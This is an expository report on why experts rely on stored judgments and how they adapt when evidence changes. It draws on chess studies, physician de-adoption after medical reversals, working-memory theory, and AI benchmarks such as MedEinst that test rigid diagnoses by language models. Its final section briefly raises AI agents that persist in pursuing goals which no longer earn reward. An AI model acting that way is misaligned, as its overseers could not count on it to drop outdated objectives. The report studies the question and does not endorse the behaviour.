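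In the mate problem, players who found the shorter win spent 7 to 10 seconds looking for it, about as long as those who failed, who spent 8 or 9. Bilalić and colleagues therefore think the players differed in what they had stored in memory. A grandmaster has met the rarer pattern often enough for it to come to mind in those few seconds, while a candidate master knows it but can't retrieve it in time. On this account, the strongest players can get past a familiar solution because they have many other solutions stored.

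Bilalić and colleagues designed a third experiment to reduce that advantage. They recruited twelve specialists in a particular opening, who all knew a standard plan and the one detail that makes it bad. The players correctly chose the plan in one position and rejected it in another that contained the detail. A third position kept the detail but included other changes that made the plan good again. Four of the five grandmasters found it, and none of the other seven players did, though most had thought of the plan and dismissed it.

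This time the obstacle was a stored reason not to do something. The grandmasters recovered because they were dissatisfied with the other plans and looked again, more closely, at the one they had rejected. That looks more like careful thinking than quick retrieval, although the researchers add that judging the alternatives unsatisfactory also takes knowledge. With twelve players and one position, the experiment can't separate the contributions of careful thinking and stored knowledge.

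Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000) found a similar effect in Australian bushfire fighters. Experts predicted opposite directions of spread for a fire depending on the context in which they saw the problem. According to Bilalić and colleagues, one senior expert solved the contradictory problem that confused all the others. One person is weak evidence, but the result fits the chess findings.

### Stable fields and changing ones

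In management research, *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility* (Dane, 2010) describes how experts can get stuck through cognitive entrenchment, a high level of stability in their schemas for a field. Dane proposes that entrenchment depends on expertise, the task environment and where people direct their attention. People whose field keeps changing have to keep revising their schemas, and people who also attend to matters outside their field have other ideas to draw on. If Dane is right, experts can stay flexible without losing expertise.

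Dane's article is theoretical, but some of the evidence already described bears on it. Shiffrin and Schneider's swap of targets and distractors badly hurt performance after consistent practice but hardly at all after varied practice, as Dane would predict. The accountants fit Dane's argument less well, because tax law changes often and the most experienced practitioners still stumbled. They may have been used to change in general but treated that particular deduction as settled. If so, entrenchment would apply to parts of a person's knowledge rather than to the whole person.

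*Change is Hard* (Chen, Bisberg and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of whether people adjust when incentives differ. The study followed 4,830 people who had played at least 50 competitive matches of both League of Legends and Teamfight Tactics, video games that the same company makes and revises about every two weeks. In League of Legends, teams of five choose their characters before the match, and players tend to do better if they specialize in a few. In Teamfight Tactics, each player builds a team from units that appear partly at random, and players do better if they can change plans.

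Chen and colleagues measured how widely each person's choices ranged. For League of Legends, they sorted characters into 21 styles of play and calculated

flexibility = 1 − average gap between the favourite style's share of games and each style's share

Someone who always plays one style scores about 0.05, someone who splits their games equally between two styles scores 0.55, and someone who plays all 21 equally scores 1. The score for Teamfight Tactics works the same way, with combinations of units in place of styles.

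Players who were flexible in one game tended to be flexible in the other, and this predicted a player's flexibility better than their win rate did. Elite players, roughly the top 1 percent, came closer to the degree of flexibility that their main game rewards. But elite League of Legends players were slightly less flexible in Teamfight Tactics than ordinary League of Legends players, which suggests that they carried their specialization over to a game that punishes it. Chen and colleagues conclude that elite players adapt only in part.

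The penalties were small, though. In their model, going from the bottom of the flexibility scale to the top was associated with winning 0.9 percentage points less often in League of Legends and 3.5 points more often in Teamfight Tactics. Both games also match people with opponents of similar strength, which keeps everyone's win rate near 50 percent and hides much of the effect of playing badly. Someone who enjoys variety can therefore have it in League of Legends and lose only about one more match in a hundred. Chen and colleagues attribute the consistency largely to stable personal preferences. They compared how people played two games they already played and didn't observe anyone before and after a switch, so the study can't show that skill in one game caused the habits in the other.

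The study does help with Dane's idea in one respect. Frequent updates force players to replace their favourite characters and tactics, but a player can replace all of them over a year and still be a specialist. An environment that changes often may weaken particular responses without weakening the general approach that produced them.

### The kind of change, and years versus skill

Across these results, rigidity appears to rise with skill when a change invalidates stored knowledge, and to fall with skill when that knowledge remains sound but the person needs a less obvious part of it. In the chess problems, the rules stayed the same, so what a grandmaster knew was still true, including the rarer checkmate. Stronger players knew more alternatives to the familiar answer, and the effect weakened as skill increased. A deep change to the rules of bridge makes many stored judgments wrong, so having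 more of them helps less. Changing the names barely affects what experts rely on, and novices suffer more than experts do.

The evidence for the rising part is weaker. It comes from comparisons of experts with novices, and in bridge the experts kept their lead. The evidence for the falling part covers players from average club level to grandmaster, but only on problems whose best solution an average grandmaster could find. On harder problems, even some of the strongest players missed the best solution.

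The studies also rank their experts differently. Chess ratings measure how well people play, while Marchant and colleagues divided their practitioners by experience, which can be a poor guide to performance, as Ericsson's typists and therapists show. Experience strengthens whatever a person does often, whether or not they get better at it. If the tax result holds up, practitioners with thirty years of experience and middling skill would be most at risk from a change in the law, because they would have the strongest habits and the fewest alternatives to them.

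## Physicians after the evidence reverses

A tax practitioner can look up the date a rule changed, but a physician more often learns from a clinical trial that something she has done for years doesn't help. Researchers can then search hospital and insurance records to see whether physicians stopped doing it. The records show roughly how readily working experts drop a stored judgment, but not how much they had stored or how much they deliberated.

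A medical reversal occurs when a better trial contradicts an established practice, and de-adoption occurs when clinicians give the practice up. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, published in 2019, covered 3,017 randomized trials of medical practices from three leading journals, mostly published between 2003 and 2017. In 396 of them, or 13 percent, an established practice turned out no better than an older or lesser form of care. But 1,373 of the trials tested new treatments, which had no established use to reverse. Reversals made up 24 percent of the remaining 1,644.

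This doesn't mean a quarter of ordinary medicine is useless, because researchers have more reason to test practices they doubt, and the editors of three journals chose which trials to publish. The reviewers also counted a practice as established even if only a few physicians used it outside trials.

### The heart-rhythm drugs

After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) explain in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* that these beats are a risk factor for sudden death and that physicians often treated them with drugs. Physicians could see on a heart monitor that the drugs suppressed the beats, but they were assuming that fewer beats would mean fewer deaths.

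The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that assumption. It began in June 1987, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. The researchers gave patients one of three drugs, then randomly assigned those who responded to continue on a drug or take a placebo. In April 1989 they stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because more patients were dying on them than on placebo. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The researchers stopped the third drug in 1991, also because of excess deaths.

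Suppressing extra beats was an instrumental goal, and the drugs achieved it while making patients more likely to die. A physician could hardly have discovered this from her own practice. If she treated 20 such patients, she would expect about 1.7 deaths in ten months with the drugs and 0.7 without them. Some heart attack patients die whatever she does, and she never sees how the same 20 would have done without the drugs. But she does see the extra beats suppressed on the monitor nearly every time. The shopper with the stale supermarket preference at least pays the higher prices herself, whereas this physician's experience would keep confirming the wrong value. She could correct it only by trusting a published table over what she had seen.

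### How fast practice changes

Physicians sometimes respond quickly when evidence reverses. Niven, Mrklas and colleagues (2015) reviewed 109 publications in *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices*, and their examples include a rapid fall in hormone therapy use after a trial.

Other practices have lasted much longer. From 1984 onward, several studies found that routine episiotomy, a cut to widen the opening during birth, benefits neither mothers nor babies. Yet Howard and Hockenberry (2019) report that in 1994 the average physician in Pennsylvania still made the cut in 54 percent of vaginal births. In an earlier presentation, they called this "cognitive inertia", meaning that beliefs persist despite contradictory evidence.

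*The slow de-implementation of non-evidence-based treatments in low back pain hospital care* (Coenen, de Wind and colleagues, 2022) followed five back treatments in Dutch hospitals from 1991 to 2018. For each treatment, it measured the time from the first systematic review or guideline that counted against it until use had fallen by 84 percent. The threshold is based on a theory that the last 16 percent of clinicians to accept new evidence are "laggards".

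| Treatment | Cases in 1991 | Cases in 2018 | Fall since first review or guideline | Years to an 84% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed rest for non-specific back pain | 13,363 | 789 | 91% | 18 |
| Bed rest for a herniated disc | 26,649 | 4,608 | 81% | Not reached |
| Disc surgery for a narrowed spinal canal | 11,691 | 1,259 | 86% | 17 |
| Spinal fusion | 482 | 108 | 85% | 19 |
| Invasive pain treatment | 1,053 | 687 | 75% | Not reached |

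Spinal fusion and invasive pain treatment became more common before they declined, so their falls look larger than the 1991 and 2018 figures suggest.

A steady decline of 84 percent over 18 years is about 10 percent a year. Individual physicians didn't necessarily revise their judgments at that rate. Many who were practising in the mid-1990s had retired by 2013, and younger colleagues who had learned the new guidelines took their place, so use could fall a long way even if nobody changed their mind. The researchers also counted bed rest as a hospital admission, so a general move toward treating people at home would look like de-adoption.

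The Incidental Economist's *It's Hard for Doctors to Unlearn Things* compares how readily intensive care physicians adopted a practice with how readily they dropped it. After a 2001 trial favoured keeping patients' blood sugar within a tight range, the share of admissions treated this way rose from 17 percent to about 23 percent by 2009. New evidence then linked the practice to more deaths, but the share did not fall from 2009 through 2012. The figures show that physicians failed to respond to a warning of harm. They are weaker evidence that physicians find it harder to drop a practice than to adopt one, because the rise had also been slow, at about three quarters of a percentage point a year. A fall at that rate would have lowered the share by only about two points by 2012.

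### Anemia drugs after the TREAT trial

People with chronic kidney disease often become anemic, and physicians treat the anemia with epoetin or darbepoetin, drugs that prompt the body to make red blood cells. In the TREAT trial, published in October 2009, some patients received darbepoetin to raise their hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, to 13 grams per deciliter. The others received it only if their level fell below 9. Aiming higher didn't reduce deaths, heart problems or kidney problems, and it led to more strokes. In June 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its warning and advised physicians to use the lowest dose that would reduce the need for transfusions.

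Vu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uptake of evidence by physicians*, used insurance claims to follow prescribing in three groups of patients who weren't on dialysis. One group had commercial insurance, and the other two had different forms of Medicare, the US public programme mainly for people over 65. Use was already falling before TREAT, probably in part because earlier trials had raised similar concerns. Among commercially insured patients, epoetin use fell from 16 to 10 percent between January 2007 and September 2009, and darbepoetin use fell from 12 to 8 percent.

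After TREAT, epoetin use fell faster in all three groups. But the decline of darbepoetin, the drug TREAT tested, slowed in two groups and didn't change in the third. In the commercial group, the monthly decline grew from 0.07 to 0.25 percentage points for epoetin and shrank from 0.13 to 0.03 for darbepoetin. When the FDA revised its warning, darbepoetin use dropped immediately in all three groups, by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points. Vu and colleagues suggest that physicians took the FDA's action as stronger evidence than the trial.

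They also conclude that nephrologists (kidney specialists) were largely more responsive than primary care physicians, but their detailed results support this only weakly. After the trial, the monthly trends of the two specialties didn't reliably differ for either drug in any group. The clearest difference came after the FDA's revision, when nephrologists cut darbepoetin by about two points more among commercially insured patients, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Nephrologists also prescribed these drugs more often to begin with, so, as with the bridge experts, a larger drop in points can be a similar drop in proportion.

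The physician's age had no consistent effect. Among patients in privately run Medicare plans, physicians under 50 cut darbepoetin less than older ones after the trial but cut epoetin more. If older physicians were generally more attached to what they had always done, they should have cut both drugs less.

### Years in practice

The best-known evidence that experience makes physicians worse comes from *The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005), a review of studies that compared physicians' knowledge or quality of care with their age or years in practice. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021) covers the studies published over the following sixteen years and reports a very different result.

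| Performance as experience increases | Studies up to mid-2004 | Mid-2004 to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Worse on some or all measures | 45 (73%) | 14 (22%) |
| No association | 13 (21%) | 22 (35%) |
| Better on some or all measures | 2 (3%) | 27 (43%) |
| Better at first, then worse | 2 (3%) | Not reported separately |

The two reviews may disagree because they cover different kinds of performance. All twelve studies of knowledge in the 2005 review found that more experienced physicians knew less. In the later review, experience was associated with safer care, particularly in surgery. Practice may keep improving a surgeon's technique while facts learned in medical school go out of date. *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (Heybati, Jacox and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in 17 studies. Patients of older surgeons generally had somewhat lower mortality, though the differences were often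 unreliable. In the few studies of non-surgical care, patients of younger physicians tended to survive more often.

Choudhry's result fits what Ericsson calls arrested development and what Dane calls entrenchment. But most of the studies compare older and younger physicians at one point in time, and many measure whether physicians do something new, such as a recommended screening test. Someone who never took up a new test hasn't necessarily clung to an old one. One survey of 1,211 physicians in the 2005 review is more relevant because it covered disproved treatments for heart attacks, such as giving lidocaine to prevent rhythm problems. Physicians under 40 were less likely to believe in them. But some of these physicians may have trained after lidocaine lost favour, and so had no stored judgment to drop.

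*Primary Care Physician Characteristics and Low-Value Care Provision in Japan* reports that physicians aged 40 or over provided more care of little or no benefit to patients than younger physicians did, but the gap did not keep growing with age. Compared with physicians under 40, those in their forties provided 2.0 more such services per 100 patients each year, those in their fifties 2.3 more, and those aged 60 or over 2.1 more. This pattern doesn't fit the idea that every further year of practice makes physicians more likely to keep using old treatments.

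When researchers directly measured how physicians abandon a practice, more experience sometimes went with faster change. *De-adoption and exnovation in the use of carotid revascularization* (Bekelis, Skinner and colleagues, 2017) followed 9,158 US physicians who operated on narrowed neck arteries to prevent strokes. Trials had long compared the operation with drug treatment, and its use fell by 37.7 percent between 2006–07 and 2012–13. Physicians with more than 25 years of experience cut back more than those with fewer than 12. The size of the extra reduction is uncertain, because the abstract gives 23.0 percent and the main text 15.9 percent. Some older surgeons were presumably doing fewer operations as they neared retirement, but the researchers adjusted for changes in each surgeon's total number of procedures.

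Physicians also differ in ways that age and specialty don't explain. The ACCORD Lipid trial found that adding a fibrate, a drug that lowers blood fats, to a statin helped people with type 2 diabetes no more than the statin alone. Fibrate use had been rising among patients with commercial insurance and those in private Medicare plans, and it began to fall after the trial. Yet 45 percent of physicians treating the commercial patients and 48 percent of those treating the Medicare patients prescribed fibrates increasingly often after the trial. The physicians' recorded characteristics explained essentially none of the variation. Because the average decline was small, even moderate variation among physicians would leave a large minority increasing their prescribing.

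*Patient and provider-level factors associated with changes in utilization of treatments* (Smith, Desai and colleagues, 2020) found that in traditional Medicare, the use of one fibrate fell by only 0.01 percentage points a quarter, from 6.9 percent of diabetic patients on statins. Dronedarone is a heart-rhythm drug that a trial had shown to be unsafe for people with permanent atrial fibrillation. Its use among such patients fell by 0.13 points a quarter from 3.8 percent, a pace that would end it in about seven years. Physicians may react more strongly to evidence of harm than to evidence of uselessness, although two drugs can't establish that. Cardiologists dropped dronedarone faster than primary care physicians did, which is stronger evidence than the kidney study that specialists respond faster.

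A physician's knowledge may matter more than years of experience. HealthDay's *Greater Physician Knowledge Linked to Lower Use of Low-Value Services* (2026) describes a study of 7,089 US general internists who took the American Board of Internal Medicine's knowledge assessment. Among patients whose physician scored in the top quarter, 28.6 percent received at least one of 25 low-value services in a year, compared with 31.0 percent for the bottom quarter. The difference is small, and researchers from the board that runs the assessment led the study. Still, the result is consistent with the chess problems, in which the strongest players were the least likely to settle for the familiar answer.

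### Other reasons to continue

*De-adopting Low-Value Care* (2020) argues that evidence, the influence of eminent colleagues, and money determine whether physicians give up a practice. Bekelis and colleagues found signs that money mattered. Across the six specialties that operated on neck arteries, the larger the operation's share of a specialty's work, the less that specialty cut back. Vascular surgeons reduced their use by 32.3 percent and cardiologists by 77.5 percent. But surgeons also get the most practice at the operation that earns them the most, so habit would produce the same pattern as a financial motive. Vascular surgeons may also be better at the operation than cardiologists, which would be a good reason to continue.

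Patients' wishes also influence treatment. Coenen and colleagues note that clinicians want to keep a good relationship with their patients, and someone in severe back pain may not accept advice to wait. But neither payment nor patient demand seems likely to explain all the variation. Harvard Medical School's *Cause for Concern* reports that some surgeons operated on 2 to 3 percent of their patients with new knee arthritis, while others in the same cities operated on 26 to 31 percent.

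Official advice can also lag behind the evidence. The FDA revised its warning 20 months after TREAT. A physician who waited for the revision responded slowly, but she may have wanted an expert body to weigh the trial for her, which is reasonable.

A physician may also doubt the trial itself. In TREAT, more patients in the placebo group received intravenous iron, which also treats anemia, and critics argued that this made the comparison unfair. The trial enrolled only people with type 2 diabetes, so its results may not apply to other kidney patients. Trials that contradict a practice are also sometimes wrong. The 2019 reviewers counted 415 reversals, then removed 19 because later systematic reviews, which pool all the trials of a practice, refuted them. Systematic reviews had confirmed 53 percent of the remaining 396, and the rest had inconclusive reviews or none.

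Physicians can also object that a lack of evidence for a treatment isn't evidence against it. For *Why are physicians not persuaded by scientific evidence?* (2006), Sekimoto, Imanaka and colleagues interviewed physicians in Japan after government-led guidelines labelled the standard eye drops for cataracts as lacking evidence of effectiveness. The label greatly upset ophthalmologists and their professional societies.

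### What a claims record leaves out

Suppose two nephrologists both prescribe darbepoetin to a patient in 2010. One has done so for years and hasn't thought about the TREAT trial. The other has read it, noticed the imbalance in iron treatment, and decided to continue with a lower hemoglobin target. Both send the insurer the same bill, but the first is relying on a cached value, while the second has recomputed it and disagrees with the drug's critics.

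This problem is especially hard to solve with the data that Vu and colleagues used. The FDA had told physicians to use less of these drugs and reserve them for certain patients, not to stop using them. But the study didn't examine doses, so a nephrologist who halved every dose on the day of the warning would look the same as one who ignored it. Nor could the researchers see whether the treatment was appropriate for each patient.

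A fall in prescribing is just as ambiguous. A physician may stop because she has reconsidered the treatment, because her hospital has removed it from its list, or because an insurer has made the paperwork tedious. Researchers also can't tell from claims records whether a given physician has heard of the trial, whereas in a devaluation test they make sure that people know the reward is gone.

Researchers could learn more by finding out what physicians know and then varying the case. A nephrologist who doubts that TREAT applies beyond the diabetic patients it covered would prescribe less to diabetics and continue with everyone else, while one who relies on a cached value would treat both groups the same. Roczniewska, Augustsson and colleagues (2025), in *Relative importance and interactions of factors influencing low-value care provision*, took a step in this direction by giving 593 Swedish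 primary care physicians hypothetical cases to see how factors affect their decisions separately and together. Such experiments can separate the effect of a patient's request from that of a financial incentive, which claims records seldom can. But physicians reading a written case know they are being studied, and may think harder about it than about the twentieth patient of the day.

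## Working-memory limits as the cause of expert caching

One explanation of expert caching is that people can keep only a few things in mind at once, so they have to store conclusions instead of working them out again. A physician seeing her twentieth patient of the day, for example, can't go back to the clinical trials each time. If this memory limit is the cause, an AI system without it might cache much less.

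The experiments behind this theory measure how much people can briefly hold in mind. They don't measure how much people have stored, how much they deliberate or how readily they drop a stored judgment, so the claim that limited capacity causes caching is an inference these experiments don't test.

### Four slots

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller summarized evidence that people can remember about seven chunks in short-term memory tasks. Nelson Cowan's *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) describes that number as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and argues from a wide range of data that the real limit is three to five. For chess positions, this gives

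pieces recalled = items held × pieces per item

Suppose a chess position has 20 pieces. A player who can hold four items in working memory recalls 4 pieces if each item is a single piece, but all 20 if each is a five-piece chunk. With Miller's seven items, three-piece chunks would be enough. Template theory assumes that people hold only about three visual items (Gobet, 2000, *Some Shortcomings of Long-Term Working Memory*), so each chunk would need nearly seven pieces. A low estimate of capacity is therefore one reason to expect masters to have very large chunks.

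Thinking ahead uses working memory, which has only a few slots. A chess player comparing two moves may need to remember four items: the two moves, the position she is imagining, and her verdict on the line she has just finished. Chunking theory assumes that practice doesn't add slots. If so, she can improve only by packing more into each item or by leaving out steps. A stored verdict such as "this endgame is lost" does both, since it takes up only one slot and shortens her search.

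The argument from working-memory limits is weaker where people can write things down. A student and a professor solving physics problems on paper can both see their intermediate results, which relieves much of the burden on memory. The professor still starts from a schema on routine problems, so limited working memory probably isn't the whole reason experts rely on schemas.

### Whether experts outgrow the limit

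In 1995 Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed that experts learn to get around the limit on working memory. In their theory of long-term working memory, experts quickly store intermediate results in long-term memory and keep only the cues for finding them in short-term memory. For example, someone reading a technical text has to draw on far more than four items from earlier pages (the example is from Hambrick's 1998 summary of their paper).

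Experts can find this material again because they have linked it to things they already know, or because they have a retrieval structure, a stable, practised set of cues. One ancient memory technique uses the rooms of a familiar building as cues. A person imagines walking through the building and leaving one item in each room, then later repeats the imagined walk to recall the items.

The theory works well for people who practise remembering. Delaney (2018), in *The Role of Long-Term Working Memory and Template Theory*, describes Rajan, a memorist expert at recalling digits, who had to recall strings made from ten arbitrary symbols, such as @ and #. He practised converting the symbols into digits, and after eight sessions he could recall 26 symbols. *Memorization and recall of very long lists* (2012) describes Chao Lu, who memorized lists of 300 digits by turning them into stories. When the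 researchers tried to make his stories interfere with one another, he changed how he encoded the digits to reduce the confusion.

Chess is a harder case. Ericsson and Kintsch proposed that strong players have a retrieval structure that corresponds to the 64 squares of the board. A player with such a structure should be able to store any position, even a random one, if the pieces appear slowly enough. Gobet collected several results that don't fit:

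- Masters who studied a random position for a full minute recalled no more than about 70 percent of it. When they heard one piece every two seconds, they recalled no more than about 60 percent.
- Players who saw or heard the pieces one at a time remembered them better when the pieces came in familiar groups than in scrambled order.
- Saariluoma dictated games to masters at two seconds a move and asked for the position after 30 moves, counting both sides. They recalled over 90 percent when the moves came from a real game or were random but legal. When the moves could be illegal, they recalled only about 20 percent.

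Whether a move was legal made a difference, which it shouldn't have if players simply updated 64 labelled squares. Saariluoma's explanation is that random legal moves take a long time to destroy the familiar chunks, whereas illegal moves destroy them quickly.

Chess masters also memorize real positions too quickly to be storing them piece by piece. An earlier review by Gobet reports that they recalled about 70 percent of a 26-piece position after seeing it for one second. That is about 18 pieces, or roughly a twentieth of a second each, while the other experts Ericsson and Kintsch discuss had at least a second per item. Ericsson and Kintsch could say that players store whole patterns, but then the patterns explain the result and the 64-square retrieval structure they propose adds little.

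In *Retrieval structures and schemata*, Gobet (2000) reports that Ericsson and Kintsch said they had excluded studies of expert memory unless superior memory defined the expertise, and that for chess their theory concerned how players choose moves. Gobet replied that a theory without an account of search or evaluation can't explain move choice either.

The evidence favours templates as the explanation for memory of chess positions, though templates help only when a position resembles one the player knows. Gobet accepts that memorists use retrieval structures. Both sides agree that experts store new material in long-term memory much faster than Chase and Simon thought, so experts in their own field can work with more than the four items that working memory alone would hold. Working memory may still limit them somewhat, though. Delaney notes that long, demanding interruptions impair reading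 comprehension, at least in people with small working memories, and that people with larger working memories do better at some skilled tasks.

The dispute matters for caching because a retrieval structure holds facts about the present situation, while a cached value is a judgment made in the past. An expert who could keep many intermediate results accessible would find it easier to recompute a judgment. If limited working memory were the only reason for caching, such an expert should rely on stored judgments less than a novice does. Chess masters play well with very little time to calculate, so they don't seem to rely on stored judgments less.

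### Caching to save time and effort

A broader theory treats caching as a sensible response to the cost of thinking, whatever makes thinking costly. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose that people tend to use whichever way of deciding has the highest net value:

net value = expected quality of the result − cost of the time and mental resources used

The cost depends on what else the person could have done with the same time and attention. Suppose the shopper from the first section has both supermarkets' prices on her phone, and comparing them takes 20 minutes. If her time is worth $20 an hour, the comparison costs about $6.67. She should go to her usual shop if comparing saves an average of $4 a week, but compare if it would save $12.

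But she may not know that the saving has risen to $12, since the easiest way to find out is to compare. Lieder and Griffiths therefore judge a method by the information a person has, and a person can sensibly keep an outdated value for a while. They also think evolution and learning have mostly settled in advance which shortcuts people use, so people don't do this sum each time. A person's sense of when a question deserves more thought is therefore also stored, and it can go out of date too.

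In their theory, Lieder and Griffiths always count the time that each mental step takes, but treat limited working memory as an optional constraint. The theory therefore predicts caching wherever computation takes time or energy, even in a system with unlimited working memory. It also predicts that people will rethink more when the stakes are high. In one analysis they review, imagining a single outcome is enough if the action takes at most three times as long as imagining that outcome, but higher stakes justify imagining more.

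The same reasoning explains why people have subgoals. An agent with unlimited computation could score every possible outcome of every action and pick the best action. People instead save computation by choosing a subgoal and planning only how to reach it, as Cushman and Morris also proposed. Thomas Griffiths develops this approach in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), where he traces many features of human intelligence to limits on time, computation and communication.

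Several findings support the theory. Lieder and Griffiths cite a study in which people combined planning and habit according to how much time they had. In other work they review, people's planning achieved about 86 percent of the best possible balance between good decisions and time spent. *Chunking as a rational solution to the speed–accuracy trade-off* (Wu, Éltető and colleagues, 2023) presents a model of how people respond to sequences of cues, which learns longer chunks when it favours speed over accuracy. Time pressure alone could therefore produce chunking.

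The theory is also hard to refute. Researchers choose which mental steps to include and how heavily to penalize each one, and when a prediction fails, the method is to revise those assumptions and try again. Russek and colleagues reduced this freedom in their study of online chess by estimating from the games how much a player loses by thinking for another second. Their model reproduced the general pattern of players' thinking times but not the details. Some results also go against the theory. For example, people gather more evidence than they should before deciding in simple perceptual tasks.

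Chess experts may rely on stored judgments because working memory is limited or because thinking takes time. Researchers could test these explanations by letting players move pieces on a second board while they think, which would relieve working memory but keep the time limit. If players then relied on stored judgments much less, limited working memory would be an important cause. If they relied on them about as much as before, the time that thinking takes would be the better explanation.

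### Which human limits AI systems share

Most current AI agents use language models, which work from a context (the text available to them as they produce their next words). These models have some human limits but not others.

| Human limit | What matches in current AI systems | What differs | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three to five items in working memory | Other items in the context disrupt retrieval | The context can contain whole books word for word | Whether poor retrieval makes a model rely more on stored judgments |
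| Slow, serial thought | A model writes out its reasoning one piece of text at a time | Developers can run many copies at once | Whether thinking gets cheaper, all things considered, as agents improve |
| One lifetime of experience | Training is finite | A model trains on far more text than a person could read, and its copies share the result | How much of what it stored has gone out of date |
| A small supply of energy | Every computation uses energy | AI systems use far more than a brain, and their operators can buy more | How strongly the cost of energy pushes a system toward stored answers |

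The closest match is in working memory, which is surprising because a model doesn't forget the text in its context. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tested 15 models on the N-back task, where the model must say whether the current item matches the one N places earlier. Like people, the models did worse as N grew, and many of their mistakes involved lures. In a 2-back task, for example, the last letter of B, K, T, B is a lure because it matches the letter three places back, not two.

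Gong then looked inside the models and found that when they missed a match, the parts responsible for the task had usually attended to the right item, but competing items had corrupted the decision. The limit was therefore in using the item rather than finding it, which agrees with theories that attribute human forgetting to interference. The models had at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), far fewer than the leading models, so they may share the human limit more than leading models do.

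*Unable to Forget* (2025) found that interference limited retrieval well before the context was full. In one test, models had to track changing values, and the researchers made those values longer, much as psychologists use longer words to strain human memory. Some models stayed accurate until the values reached a certain length. Such interference could make a model act on an old entry after a newer one has replaced it. But both studies measure retrieval, not choice, so they don't show that a model with poor retrieval falls back on judgments it learned in training.

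The limit on time is harder to compare, because time spent thinking has to be weighed against what else the same resources could do. Faster chips let an agent recheck a judgment in less time, but a more capable agent could also do more valuable work in that time. If chips become twice as fast and an hour of computing becomes twice as valuable, a recheck displaces work of the same value as before. The agent's decisions may also matter more, which would make rechecking more worthwhile. So the theory predicts that more capable agents will recompute more only if the benefit of rechecking rises faster than the value of the work it displaces.

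The other limits push people toward caching, but a short lifetime limits how much they can cache. Someone who lives to 100 is awake for only about 580,000 hours. A model trained on far more text than a person could read in that time can have stored answers for many situations that no single person has met. Removing this limit should therefore lead to more caching.

The chess program Stockfish shows that a system can need stored judgments even without a narrow working memory. It examines far more positions than a person can, but as Russek and colleagues describe, it evaluates the positions at the end of its search with a trained neural network. That fits the broader theory, since even a fast computer can't search most chess positions to the end of the game.

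Training may also store judgments in a neural network whether or not any limit requires it. Developers repeatedly adjust the network's parameters to make better outputs more likely, and the basic procedure doesn't check whether the network could have worked out the answer afresh. Human memory may be similar in this respect. On Logan's account of practice, people store a record of whatever they attend to, whether or not they will need it.

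A system may acquire stored judgments for one reason and rely on them for another. Researchers could test how much the effort of reasoning matters by deducting points from an agent's score for each reasoning step, letting some of its stored judgments go out of date, and then removing the penalty. If the agent began to recompute, the penalty had been keeping it from checking those judgments. If it kept using the old ones, more computing power wouldn't be enough to correct them.

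## Rigidity and look-ahead in AI systems

A language model can have a whole book in its context and still give the usual answer to a question that someone has changed. Researchers have begun to test for this with designs taken from human studies of the Einstellung effect. Most of these tests measure rigid answers, where a system works on the right task, such as diagnosing a patient, but fails because it relies on a stored solution. There is much less evidence about persistent goals, where a system may act skilfully but pursue something that no longer earns any reward. Persistent goals are more directly relevant to whether an agent would drop a stored value.

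### Medical cases with a changed finding

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, built 5,383 pairs of written cases covering 49 diseases. The control case in each pair describes a patient with a certain disease. The altered case keeps most of the description but replaces the findings that distinguish this disease from a similar one, so the similar disease becomes the correct diagnosis. A model that goes by overall resemblance will give the same diagnosis both times. Their main measure, the bias trap rate, is the share of such errors among the pairs whose control case the model got right:

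bias trap rate = pairs where the model repeats the control diagnosis on the altered case ÷ pairs where it got the control case right

Gemini 2.5 Pro had a trap rate of 60.9 percent. Out of every 1,000 pairs, it got about 536 control cases right. On the altered versions of those cases, it repeated the old diagnosis in 326, found the new one in 110, and gave another wrong answer in 100. The following table shows the results for other models, with the last three columns given as shares of the pairs whose control case the model got right.

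| Model | Control cases right | Old diagnosis on altered case | Correct new diagnosis | Another wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 44% | 54% | 26% | 20% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 40% | 43% | 29% | 27% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 41% | 43% | 28% | 29% |

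All six models gave the old diagnosis more often than the new one, so they seem rigid. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated the old diagnosis less often than GPT-5 and found the new one no more often, so a lower trap rate doesn't always mean better diagnosis. The models got only about half of the control cases right, or fewer. Chen and colleagues chose cases in which two diseases were almost equally likely, so some of the errors on altered cases probably reflect difficulty rather than attachment to a familiar answer.

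They found no meaningful correlation between a model's size and its robustness. They also suggest that larger models develop stronger expectations, which make them overlook contrary evidence. Their results fit the first claim better than the second, because they don't show that greater size made models less robust. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the control cases and had high trap rates, but the comparison doesn't include their sizes. Among the three Qwen3 models, the trap rate fell between 14 billion and 32 billion parameters and then stayed the same.

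Changing the procedure helped more. Chen and colleagues had the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model search the medical literature for findings that separate the candidate diseases, and note any expected findings that were missing. Its trap rate fell from 43 to 38 percent, and its accuracy on control cases rose from 40 to 55 percent. Without such a procedure, models often missed the decisive evidence, and GPT-5 ignored the key symptoms completely in more than 35 percent of its errors.

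### Long reasoning that returns to the familiar problem

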